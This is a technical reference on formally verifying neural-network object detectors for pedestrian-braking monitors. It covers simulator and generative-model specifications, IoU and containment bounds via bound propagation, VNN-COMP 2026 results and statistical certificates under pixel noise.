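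The test used black-and-white images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels, in which each white pixel is an obstacle. A network had to raise an alert whenever an obstacle lay in the bottom half. The fastest of four solvers proved that the network never missed such an obstacle, taking 0.04 seconds for the 3 by 3 images, 30 seconds for the 5 by 5 images and 434 seconds for the 7 by 7 images. At the largest size, the other three solvers had not finished after an hour.

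It is hard to tell how much this proof adds to testing. The paper counts 19,650 possible images at the largest size, and a computer could test them all in seconds. But the only constraint it describes is that every pixel is black or white, which allows about 560 trillion images. If the larger count is right, testing every image would be impractical and the proof would be worth having.

In either case, the simulator in this experiment amounts to a simple rule about pixels. A driving simulator contains a lot of code for light, shadow and texture, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave translating such code into logic to future work.

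Even if somebody solved this problem, the proof would still assume that the simulated images look like real ones and cover the variety of real situations, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues state. SMIRK's simulator has eight human figures, so a proof based on it would cover eight people in every position and light. Proving the property for several simulators would protect against the quirks of any one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain that this is possible even if the simulators have different settings, as long as they all record the few facts that matter, such as the number and positions of pedestrians.

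### Moving the camera around a real photograph

Realism is less of a problem if the proof starts from a photograph. The local properties described earlier cover changes to the pixels from noise or brightness. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) covers camera movement instead.

When a camera moves, its image of a flat surface changes by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight. The formula is

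*H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹*

K contains the focal length and the centre of the image, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, n is the direction the surface faces, and d is the surface's distance. For each pixel of the new image, the inverse of H gives the point in the original photograph that its brightness comes from, so the brightness is a known function of the camera's movement. Durand and colleagues place straight-line segments above and below this function. They then use a limit on how fast the function can change to shift the segments until every possible value lies between them, and pass these bounds to a verifier.

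They applied this to image classification networks, using 100 images from each of three standard datasets. The table shows the share of images for which the verifier proved that the network's correct answer would not change.

| Camera rotation of up to 5 degrees | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
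| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For traffic signs, the verifier proved nothing for shifts of up to a metre either, and it often ran out of time. For a separate network that indicates to pilots whether the runway is visible, it certified only 16% of the test images for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of one degree.

The method assumes that the surface is flat, that engineers know how the lens distorts the image and that nothing blocks the view. These assumptions fit road signs and lane markings better than people. The car in the running example moves 1.4 metres between two frames. A pedestrian 30 metres away then looks 5% larger, but a building 60 metres away looks 2.4% larger, so no single homography describes both.

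Rotation is an exception because, if the camera turns without shifting, the formula reduces to K R K⁻¹ and holds for a scene of any shape. An engineer could therefore start from a photograph of a real pedestrian and try to prove that the detector's box follows her when the car's nose dips. The proof would be useful, but it would cover only that pedestrian in that pose on that street, and the monitor would still have to correct its range estimate.

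### Learning to draw the images

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to write g down. However, a network can learn g from examples of states and the images they produce.

Serrano and colleagues did this for a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a second network, the decoder, on 10,000 simulated images to draw a 16 by 16 picture from the car's distance and angle to the line. Then they joined the two networks, divided the distances and angles into 400 cells, and used a verifier to check in each cell whether the estimate was always within 25 cm of the true distance. They describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that it holds for the pictures the decoder draws.

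In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues extended the idea to a whole control loop, in which a network steers an aircraft down a runway. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers called latents that account for other variation, such as where the painted dashes fall. Joining the generator to the steering network reduced the verifier's input from 128 pixels to these four numbers. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial error is less than 10 degrees, the aircraft is also near the centre within 16 seconds.

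Both errors appeared in this study. One version of the generator drew only the stretches of runway between the dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in view. Katz and colleagues checked for such omissions by computing how closely the generator could match each training image, and they chose a version that came closer. This check can detect an omission only if the training images show what was left out, and all of those images came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway.

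Extreme latent values often produced images with odd artefacts, so Katz and colleagues cut the range of each latent from ±1 to ±0.8, which hardly affected the match with the training images. This was sensible, but it means the theorem's scope depends partly on someone's judgement of what a runway looks like.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied GANs to emergency braking, but their verifier reached no conclusion for 38% of the starting distances and speeds. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty to the GAN's latents. Latents have no physical meaning, so engineers have to allow them a wide range, and the generator then produces far more images than the camera would ever take. Their model uses no latents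 and produces exactly one image for each state. In a simulated braking task, it gave a range of possible outcomes about a quarter as wide as a GAN did.

Geng and colleagues train their model to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller's actions. A controller that ignores pedestrians would therefore get a model that draws them badly. But the training also pushes the controller's action on a drawn image towards its action on the real one, so a controller that fails to brake in reality should also fail to brake in the proof. Engineers who retrain the controller also have to retrain the model. In the braking task, the simulated car's path with drawn images still differed from its path with camera images by an average of 4.45% of the state range, so a proof with a smaller safety margin might not hold for camera images.

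One image per state is also too few for a street, where a pedestrian can stand at the same distance in sun or rain. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces the latents but ties each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. The proof then covers a stated range of conditions, which an engineer can compare with the operating domain. The set of images is still slightly too large, because the model lets the conditions change independently at every step, 20 times a second.

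They tested their verifier on the same braking problem, with images of 32 by 32 pixels and starting points of up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells:

| Source of the images | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GAN, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New world model, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all of the unresolved cells were still unanalysed. The unsafe cells are weak evidence against the controller, because even a car that braked fully at once would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting points, going by the paper's braking figures. At those points the car is too close or too fast to stop in time. The complete result took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor, and it relies on the older GAN, whose latents have no physical meaning.

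Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. The model learned from simulated images, so it approximates a simulator, which itself approximates a real street. In principle, engineers could cover the difference by letting each pixel deviate from the model's image by the model's typical error, which is about 0.12 for colour images. Elboher and colleagues' traffic-sign proofs had a noise limit of 0.0001, and some of them still failed.

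The low resolution is another obstacle. If the camera in the running example took images 1,000 pixels tall, shrinking them to 32 pixels tall would leave a pedestrian at 30 metres less than two pixels high.

### Letting another network recognise the pedestrian

Cheng and colleagues used a second network to recognise the relevant images instead of drawing them. They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a motorway image and suggests where the car should go next. One property they wanted was that this network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

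Nobody can define "bends to the right" in pixels, so a small classifier, the characteriser, learned it from labelled examples. Its input comes from neurons in one of the last layers of the Audi network, so the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers. The verifier searches for neuron values that make the characteriser output "bends to the right" while the remaining layers steer far to the left.

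Allowing every possible neuron value would again make the set too wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the range of each neuron's values on the training images, and in some cases the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. They let the verifier search only within these ranges. On the road, an input monitor checks that the values stay within them and raises a warning if they don't. This is a good use of an input monitor because a warning means an assumption of the proof has failed.

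The researchers proved the property about steering far left, but couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right. They suspect the network itself is the cause.

The proof assumes that the characteriser is right about every image. If it isn't, Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image has the property but the characteriser fails to recognise it. This probability is misleading when the property is rare. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a pedestrian in the critical zone, and the characteriser misses every one of them. Then γ is 0.001, and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.9% even though the proof covers none of the pedestrian images. The share of pedestrian images that the characteriser misses would be a better measure.

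This method has a deeper problem when used for pedestrians. When Cheng and colleagues trained a characteriser to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding unneeded information before the last layers. A detector that misses a pedestrian may well have discarded the information about her by then, in which case the characteriser would miss her too. The proof would then skip exactly the images it was supposed to check, and the input monitor might not flag them as unusual.

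Xie and colleagues reduce this risk by using a separate specification network that works from the image itself. For example, the property for stop signs is that the driving network slows the car whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. They recommend training the two networks on different data, and preferably with different designs, so that they don't make the same mistakes. Regulators or testing bodies could supply standard specification networks.

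A specification network that is much better than the car's own might still be too large or slow to drive the car, so it is useful to prove that the car's small network brakes whenever the better one would. A harder problem is that the verifier searches all possible images, including noise that the specification network misclassifies. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples are often unlike anything the network would meet in use. They suggest that another specification network could recognise realistic images, but that network would also make mistakes.

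### Four hard cases

**A wheelchair user** is easy to include in principle but also easy to forget, and the omission would cause no error message, whichever method engineers use. With a formula or a simulator, somebody has to build the figure of a wheelchair user. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) includes one among its 23 simulated encounters at a crossing, but its evidence covers only those encounters. Learned models and characterisers depend on their training images, and the public dataset that Gauerhof and colleagues checked had no people with disabilities. If engineers used a photograph of a wheelchair user, their proof would apply only to that photograph.

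**A child half hidden by a parked car** is outside the requirement in the running example, which covers only people in full view. If engineers extend it to partly hidden children, they need a threshold, such as half the body being visible, because an image with only a sleeve showing beyond the bumper is almost identical to an image of a parked car with nobody behind it. A simulator can apply the threshold exactly because it has the positions of the child and the car. This is harder with photographs, which don't come with those positions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) uses a simple substitute for occlusion, sorting test images by whether the person's box is close to a vehicle's box or overlaps it. This also selects children standing in full view in front of a car. The homography method assumes that nothing blocks the view, so here it works only if the camera rotates without changing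 position.

**A person in a costume** can have almost any outline. No list of figures will include every costume, and a generator trained on ordinary pedestrians won't produce a dinosaur. A characteriser or specification network might recognise one, but nobody could rely on it. An inflatable dinosaur may also look the same whether or not somebody is inside, so no method can meet a requirement that requires a box around an occupied costume and forbids one around an empty one from the image alone. The car should brake for both, which favours the version of A that requires a box around any object of a certain size.

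A life-size **poster of a pedestrian** 30 metres away can produce nearly the same pixels as a real woman standing there. Posters often have a frame that helps to distinguish them, but a close-fitting cut-out has none. A sequence of images would help more, because a poster is flat and its image changes by a homography as the car approaches, while a real person's image doesn't change in exactly this way. A detector that takes one image at a time can't use this difference. The limit on false alarms should therefore not apply to any image that could also show a real person, which means the car will sometimes brake for a poster.

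## How is an overlap bound proved for a network?

Because nobody can yet describe every image of a pedestrian at 30 metres, most proofs about detectors start from one photograph and allow slight changes to its pixels. A verifier must then show that the detector's box stays close enough to the true box for every image in this perturbation set.

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work mainly at Airbus, prove a lower bound on IoU with a method they first called IBP IoU and later VerifIoU. The method uses bound propagation to compute a range for each edge of the box, then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges can have.

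### A range for each edge

Suppose a tiny network takes one pixel, x, between 0.4 and 0.6. Its first layer computes 2x and x, and its output is 2x minus x. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest version of the technique, computes a range for each number separately. It gives 0.8 to 1.2 for 2x and 0.4 to 0.6 for x. The output must then lie between 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

This range is sound but three times too wide, because the output is x, which stays between 0.4 and 0.6. IBP ignores that both numbers depend on the same pixel. In a deep network, such errors usually grow from layer to layer.

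A more precise method called CROWN writes its bounds as formulas in terms of the original pixels. With these formulas, 2x − x simplifies to x, so the range is exact. Real networks are harder because many of their neurons are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. If a neuron's input can be positive or negative, no straight line describes its output exactly, so CROWN uses one line that is never above the output and another that is never below it. For an input z between −1 and 1, the output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. The gap between the lines makes the final ranges wider than the true ones, but usually by much less than with IBP.

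### The worst box within the ranges

The true box in the running example, rounded to whole pixels, is 17 by 57, an area of 969 square pixels. Suppose bound propagation shows that, for every image in the perturbation set, each edge of the detector's box is within 2 pixels of the corresponding edge of the true box.

Infinitely many boxes fit this description, but it is enough to check 16 of them. Moving an edge towards its true position raises the IoU wherever the other edges are, as long as the two boxes overlap. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, and four edges with two ends each give 16 combinations. Here are three of them:

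- All four edges are 2 pixels too far in. The box measures 13 by 53 and lies inside the true box, so the IoU is 689 / 969 = 0.71.
- All four edges are 2 pixels too far out. The box measures 21 by 61 and contains the true box, so the IoU is 969 / 1,281 = 0.76.
- The box has the right size but is 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low. The two boxes share 15 × 55 = 825 square pixels, and the IoU is 825 / 1,113 = 0.74.

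No other combination gives less than 0.71, so the detector's IoU is at least 0.71 for every image in the set. This proves the usual property with a threshold of 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues compare the exact calculation with a naive method that bounds each area separately. The shared area is at least 13 × 53 = 689, and the area of the detector's box is at most 21 × 61 = 1,281. The two boxes together cover at most 969 + 1,281 − 689 = 1,561, so the IoU is at least 689 / 1,561 = 0.44. This bound is also sound, but it falls below the threshold of 0.5 because it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest, and no single box has both. In this example, the naive method can prove an IoU of 0.5 only if each edge is within about 1.7 pixels of its true position, while the exact calculation allows about 3.6.

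The paper's formula for the naive method adds the shared area in the denominator instead of subtracting it, probably because of a misprint. If the code did the same, the naive bound in this example would be only 0.21, and the experiments would make the naive method look worse than it is.

The exact calculation finds the lowest IoU for the ranges it receives, which can be lower than any IoU the noise can cause. Suppose noise can move a box 17 pixels wide up to 2 pixels left or right but can't change its size. The lowest possible IoU is then 15 / 19 = 0.79. But the ranges only limit how far each side can move, so the calculation also includes a box with both sides moved inwards by 2 pixels, and it returns 13 / 17 = 0.76.

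### Containment is easier to prove

Containment doesn't need this calculation because its four inequalities, one for each edge, are linear, and verifiers can check linear inequalities on a network's outputs directly. Some detectors return the centre and width of a box instead of its edges, but the left edge is then the centre minus half the width, which is still linear.

In the example, containment fails because each edge could be 2 pixels too far in. Engineers can fix this by moving every edge of the detector's box outwards by 2 pixels before the monitor uses it. The ranges then prove that the enlarged box always contains the pedestrian. The bottom edge of the enlarged box is at most 4 pixels too low, so a pedestrian at 30 metres never appears closer than 27.8 metres.

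Proving an IoU bound first and then applying the enlargement theorem of Schuster and colleagues would give a much worse result. For an IoU of at least 0.71, the theorem requires enlarging the box to about 1.8 times its width and height. That moves the bottom edge of a perfect box down by 23 rows, so the pedestrian appears to be about 20 metres away. Bound propagation already gives how far each edge can move, but a single IoU value discards that information, so the theorem has to allow for the whole error being on one side.

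The monitor could also use the looser definition of "covers", in which the sides enclose the pedestrian and the bottom edge is at most four rows too high or ten rows too low. This definition also takes four linear inequalities. The ranges in the example already satisfy both limits on the bottom edge, so only the sides of the box need to move outwards.

### What the method proved about a runway detector

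Cohen and colleagues tested their method on a network that helps an aircraft land by finding the runway in a camera image. They used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, seen from about 0.6 to 2 kilometres away, and reduced them to 256 by 256 pixels. The network has six layers and about 16.9 million parameters. It returns the four coordinates of a single box, with no confidence score or class, so NMS has nothing to remove.

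The proof method assumes that the same candidate box is always the most confident one. This is trivially true when there is only one candidate, but in a detector with hundreds, slight noise could change which box is most confident.

The table shows the share of runways for which the method proved an IoU of at least 0.5 under random noise in every pixel. CROWN-IBP is a less compute-intensive mixture of the two techniques described above.

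| Ranges from | IoU bound | Noise 0.0004 | Noise 0.0006 | Noise 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Exact | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |
| CROWN | Naive | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | Exact | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | Naive | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exact IoU calculation makes a large difference, but how the ranges are computed matters at least as much. At the lowest noise level, switching from CROWN to CROWN-IBP reduced the share of runways with a proven bound from 97.2% to 8.3%. With plain IBP, the method proved nothing. The percentages correspond to 36 boxes rather than 40, so 97.2% is 35 of 36 runways.

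The noise is very slight. Cohen and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values, but if it runs from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level in an ordinary digital image. On a scale of 0 to 255, the noise is even smaller. Cameras usually store whole grey levels, so at the camera's own resolution, the original photograph is the only image in this perturbation set that a camera could store. Shrinking a larger photograph can produce fractions of a grey level, however, so the proof may cover a little real camera noise.

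The method did better on changes in brightness, which shift every pixel by the same amount and so leave only one unknown. It certified 94.4% of the runways for changes of up to 0.004, about one grey level, and 66.7% for changes of up to 0.008. Both limits are still much smaller than the change in brightness when a cloud passes in front of the sun.

### Which distance and which threshold?

The guarantees were weakest when the aircraft was far from the runway. In one approach, a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed minimum IoU to 0.34. Cohen and colleagues describe this as instability in the network and suggest adding a safety net or training it differently.

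Part of the problem is probably IoU itself, which falls more for small boxes than for large ones, as it did for distant pedestrians. The smallest runway box in these images covers only 70 pixels, perhaps 7 by 10. If each edge is uncertain by 2 pixels, the box could shrink to 3 by 6, giving an IoU of 0.26, compared with 0.71 for the pedestrian's box.

The paper ends with the open question of what distance the detector should be stable at, and with what threshold. The experiment's threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and nothing in the network can show whether it is right. The distance and threshold have to come from the system that uses the box. For the braking car, the earlier calculation gives a distance between about 26 and 30 metres and allows the bottom edge to be at most four rows too high.

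In the aircraft, a second network then finds the corners of the runway in the part of the image inside the box. Another team, led by Panagiotis Kouvaros, had verified a network of this type in 2023. Cohen and colleagues compared the largest noise levels at which each network passed on every test image, which were 0.0002 for the runway detector and 0.00000001 for the corner network. They suggest, as a naive first attempt, that the two networks together can tolerate the smaller amount.

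Noise can move the detector's box, which changes the part of the image that the second network receives. The proof about the second network therefore has to cover every crop that the first network might produce, as well as the noise. The ranges for the box's edges would be a natural assumption to carry from the first proof to the second. The percentage of images on which both networks pass can also be lower than either network's own percentage. If each network passes on 90% of images, both might pass on only 80%.

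### Looking for failures as well as proofs

When bound propagation fails to prove a property, engineers don't know whether the network violates the property or the ranges were too wide. Elboher and colleagues address this by converting the question into a form that the existing verifier α,β-CROWN can handle. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and finally splits the problem into smaller cases.

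The verifier checks conditions on a network's outputs, and IoU isn't one of them. Elboher and colleagues therefore add layers to the end of the detector that compute the shared area I and the combined area U. To avoid division, they replace the condition I / U > τ with

*I − τU > 0*

For the 13 by 53 box in the running example and a threshold of 0.5, the left side is 689 − 0.5 × 969 = 204.5, so the box passes. The paper calls the new condition linear, which is true once I and U are known. But I is the width of the shared area times its height, and both depend on the network, so the verifier still has to bound a product. Containment would also avoid this product.

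They also want to prove that the detector gives the object the right class. They check the class and the IoU separately, then combine the results, which works because their detectors return only one box. With several boxes, a verifier could prove that some box always has the right class and that some box always overlaps the object, even if no single box does both.

The table compares their digit and runway results for the best version of IBP IoU they tested, which uses the exact IoU calculation with CROWN-IBP. The IoU threshold is 0.5.

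| | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 |
| Handwritten digits, IBP IoU | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Runways, Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 |
| Runways, IBP IoU | 263 | 0 | 457 |

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settles about 70% more queries than IBP IoU. All of this gain comes from counterexamples, which IBP IoU doesn't look for. Their method finds fewer proofs on both datasets, even though it takes seconds per query and IBP IoU takes about a hundredth of a second. Their runway results add up to 40 fewer queries than IBP IoU's, and the total in their text is 40 higher than in their table, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Even if all 40 missing queries were proofs, their method would still have far fewer than IBP IoU's 263.

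Using both methods would make sense. A query can't have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so the two methods together would settle at least 480 of the 680 digit queries and 522 of the 720 runway queries. Replacing CROWN-IBP with CROWN might settle more. Elboher and colleagues left CROWN out of the comparison because it didn't support the noise levels they used, but it was by far the strongest option in the earlier runway experiment.

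Raising the threshold reduced the number of proofs for traffic signs and increased the number of counterexamples. With noise of up to 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 4 of 100 signs at a threshold of 0.5 and for 58 at 0.7.

### A small YOLO in the 2026 competition

Both studies are from 2024 and used detectors that return a single box. Verification tools have since improved, and researchers now test them on a network with many candidate boxes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 tools performed on a shared set of problems when run on rented computers of equal cost.

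One set of problems uses a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2. Its designers, the team behind α,β-CROWN, replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one to make verification easier. It takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and divides it into a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell produces five candidate boxes, or 845 altogether, and the network describes each box with 25 numbers. Each of the 72 problems consists of an image, a bounded amount of noise and this postcondition:

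*At least one candidate box, with a confidence above a fixed threshold, still predicts the same object.*

A counterexample is an image for which all 845 boxes fail. A tool can prove the property by showing that one box passes for every image in the set, but the property also holds if different boxes pass for different images.

This property is closer to what a braking monitor needs than one proved for a network that can return only one box, but it is still not enough. It concerns the candidate boxes before NMS, and NMS may discard the box that passed and keep a more confident but less accurate one. Ladner and colleagues also mention no limit on how far the box may move. A monitor that computes the range from the box's bottom edge would need such a limit, and the containment inequalities could provide it.

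Five tools proved at least one of the properties:

| Tool | Properties proved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 |
| PyRAT | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 8 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries two versions of bound propagation, CROWN and a refinement of it. α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of bound propagation but adds branch and bound, which divides a hard problem into easier cases. For example, it can separate the images that give a neuron a positive input from those that give it a negative one. In each case the neuron's output is a linear function of its input, so its bounds are exact. The tool keeps dividing until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Branch and bound probably explains most of the difference between 8 proofs and 66.

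Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it came second overall in the competition. AI could therefore make building verifiers much less work, which is useful if engineers need new ones for properties like containment.

These results are much better than those of 2024, but the network is still far from one that a car could use. In the running example, shrinking a 1,000-pixel-tall image to 52 pixels would reduce a pedestrian 30 metres away to a height of 3 pixels, which is less than one grid cell. The computation needed for a proof also depends on more than the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Tools for full-size detectors have to handle both large images and the post-processing.

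### Can the verifiers be wrong?

A program that implements a sound verification method can still have bugs, so the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT.

None of these penalties came from the 72 YOLO problems, but this is weak evidence that the YOLO proofs are correct. The organisers usually detect a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, and no tool found one for any of these problems. The properties may all be true, or the counterexamples may be hard to find.

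The same uncertainty affects another set of problems, about transformer image classifiers. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT received no penalty because nobody found a counterexample. But the designers of those problems had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so they warn that the set may fail to reveal unsound tools. The α,β-CROWN team has also designed problems with hidden counterexamples to check for unsoundness, and α,β-CROWN received its own penalty on those.

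Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so the network it runs can violate a property by a tiny amount even though the exact function satisfies it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample to meet the original conditions exactly before it could overrule a proof. For a braking car, engineers could avoid much of the rounding problem by proving a slightly stricter bound than the monitor needs. If the monitor can tolerate a bottom edge four rows too high, a proof that the edge is never more than 3.9 rows too high leaves room for ordinary rounding errors.

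A better long-term safeguard would be for each tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require this eventually. A checker would still rely on someone having written the right property. The 2026 competition helped with this by introducing a new version of its specification language, VNN-LIB, that can express linear conditions on several quantities and refer to the same network more than once. An engineer could use it to write containment for a box given by its centre and width, or to apply the detector to three successive frames in one property.

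### Training a network so that it can be proved

The networks in the 2024 studies were hard to verify partly because they weren't trained to be verifiable. Certified training computes bounds during training and adjusts the network to improve its worst case as well as its ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues propose doing this for detectors. Their exact IoU calculation takes very little time compared with bound propagation, so a detector could be trained to raise the lowest possible IoU for each image. A detector for a braking monitor could instead be trained to keep the bottom edge of its box within four rows.

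Results from image classification suggest that this would help but also have a cost. Ladner and colleagues report on networks with certified training that sort small pictures into ten classes:

| Noise allowed | Correct without noise | Proved correct for all allowed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 grey levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 grey levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Two grey levels is about 20 times the noise at which the runway detector passed most of its tests, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. But training for a stronger guarantee made the network less accurate, since ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly. Proofs can also be slow, even after certified training. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties across six such networks, and it reached no answer for 2,994 of them.

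For a pedestrian detector, a similar loss of accuracy would be hard to accept. A car encounters people in dark coats much more often than noise that an attacker has chosen to defeat the detector. If certified training caused the detector to miss more of these people, the car could become more dangerous even though engineers had proved more about it. Training only for the edges and distances that matter to the monitor might reduce the loss of accuracy, because the training would not have to prevent harmless errors elsewhere.

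## What can be guaranteed for a full-size detector?

The competition's cut-down YOLO takes 52-by-52-pixel images. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO that takes 640-by-640-pixel images. The server they used had 503 GB.

A number like this could come from storing CROWN's formulas, each of which needs a coefficient for every one of the image's 1,228,800 numbers. At four bytes per coefficient, one formula takes 4.9 MB, and the formulas for a million neurons take about 4,900 GB. Interval bound propagation stores only two numbers per neuron, so it would fit in memory. But its ranges were already too wide to prove anything about the six-layer runway detector.

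For full-size detectors, researchers offer weaker guarantees, often expressed as a percentage. The meaning of a 98% guarantee depends greatly on whether it refers to noisy copies of one photograph or to pedestrians the car has never encountered.

### Random noise around one photograph

Liu and colleagues want to rule out what they call object disappearance. Let T be the true box and C the perturbation set around one photograph. The object disappears if C contains an image for which

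*max IoU(b, T) < τ*

where b runs over the final boxes with the right class, and the maximum counts as 0 if there are no such boxes. An exact proof would show that C contains no such image. Liu and colleagues instead show, with confidence of at least 1 − β, that the detector finds the object in a random image from C with probability at least 1 − α. They do this in three stages:

1. **Estimate the ranges.** Draw 30,000 random images from C and record how far each of the network's outputs moves from its value on the original photograph. Then draw a second batch, and find the smallest factor c by which all these distances must grow to cover the second batch as well. The resulting ranges form a region Z.
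2. **Check NMS.** Try to show that every combination of outputs in Z leads to an acceptable final box.
3. **Refine.** If some combination in Z loses the object, estimate how close the network's real outputs come to it. If they stay well away, cut that part out of Z and repeat the check.

The second batch needs at least

*n = 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α*

images. For α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this is 1,382 + 2 + 1,060, or about 2,440. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the random images in C then produce outputs inside Z.

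A YOLO of this size can produce 25,200 candidate boxes, but the formula doesn't depend on the number of outputs because the second batch determines only one number, c. If a factor is too small to cover 99% of the images, the chance that 688 random images all fit within it is less than 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.001. So 688 images would be enough, and the formula gives a larger number because it comes from a more general theorem. Estimating a separate limit for every output would take about a billion images.

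The complete method uses 37,000 images per object, because refinement needs samples too and adds its own chance of error. It guarantees, with 98% confidence, that the detector finds the object in at least 98% of the random images.

### Checking non-maximum suppression

Earlier verification methods for detectors left out NMS. Liu and colleagues include it by looking for one candidate box that meets two conditions for every combination of outputs in Z:

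- The box has the right class, enough confidence and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
- Any box that could displace it during NMS also has an IoU of at least τ with the true box.

If such a candidate exists, the detector finds the object, because either the candidate survives NMS or a more confident box that is also acceptable replaces it.

Boxes A and B from the start of this reference show why the second condition matters. NMS replaced the perfect Box B with Box A, whose IoU was 0.6. If τ is 0.5, Box A is still good enough. If τ is 0.7, it isn't, and because it can displace Box B, the check does not certify the pedestrian.

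An optimisation program runs this check in 4.9 seconds per object on average. The check uses no sampling, so it adds no statistical error. Like bound propagation, it can fail to certify a detector that is safe.

Only this stage depends on the property, so engineers could replace the IoU condition with the containment inequalities that a braking monitor needs. Liu and colleagues have already adapted this stage to false appearances, which are final boxes that match no labelled object. On ten photographs with three kinds of noise, no certified case failed in a million random draws. Such a certificate could support the limit on false alarms that must accompany assumption A.

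### What the certificates were worth

The main experiment used eight YOLO networks and 100 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The photographs contained 527 objects, and the noise changed each pixel value by at most one or two grey levels. To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues drew a million more random images for each object. These are the results for the largest version of YOLO11 with τ at 0.5, converted from percentages to counts:

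| Noise limit | Objects found in all million images | Certified among these | Objects missed at least once | Certified among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 390 | 370 | 137 | 4 |
| 2 grey levels | 379 | 323 | 148 | 2 |

The six certificates in the last column may still be correct, since the guarantee allows the detector to miss the object in 2% of images. The detector missed 137 objects, but it probably misses most of them even without noise, because doubling the noise added only 11 misses. The method also worked on 40 images from the researchers' own autonomous vehicles, with noise of less than one grey level.

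A much simpler test gives the same formal guarantee. It runs the complete detector on 194 random images and certifies the object if the detector finds it every time. If the detector missed the object in more than 2% of images, the chance of 194 successes would be below 2%. Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with this test. Their baseline is a sampling method that would need over 11 million images because it fits a separate limit for each candidate box.

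The three-stage method is stricter in practice because it checks every output in a region, not just the observed outputs. An object that disappears in 1% of images would pass the simple test about one time in seven. Very few of the objects that Liu and colleagues certified disappeared even once in a million images. Experiments showed this strictness, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Why random noise is a mild test

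Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. If a neuron adds up all 1,228,800 input numbers with weights of equal size, an attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the sum about 1,900 times as far as random noise with the same limit typically does.

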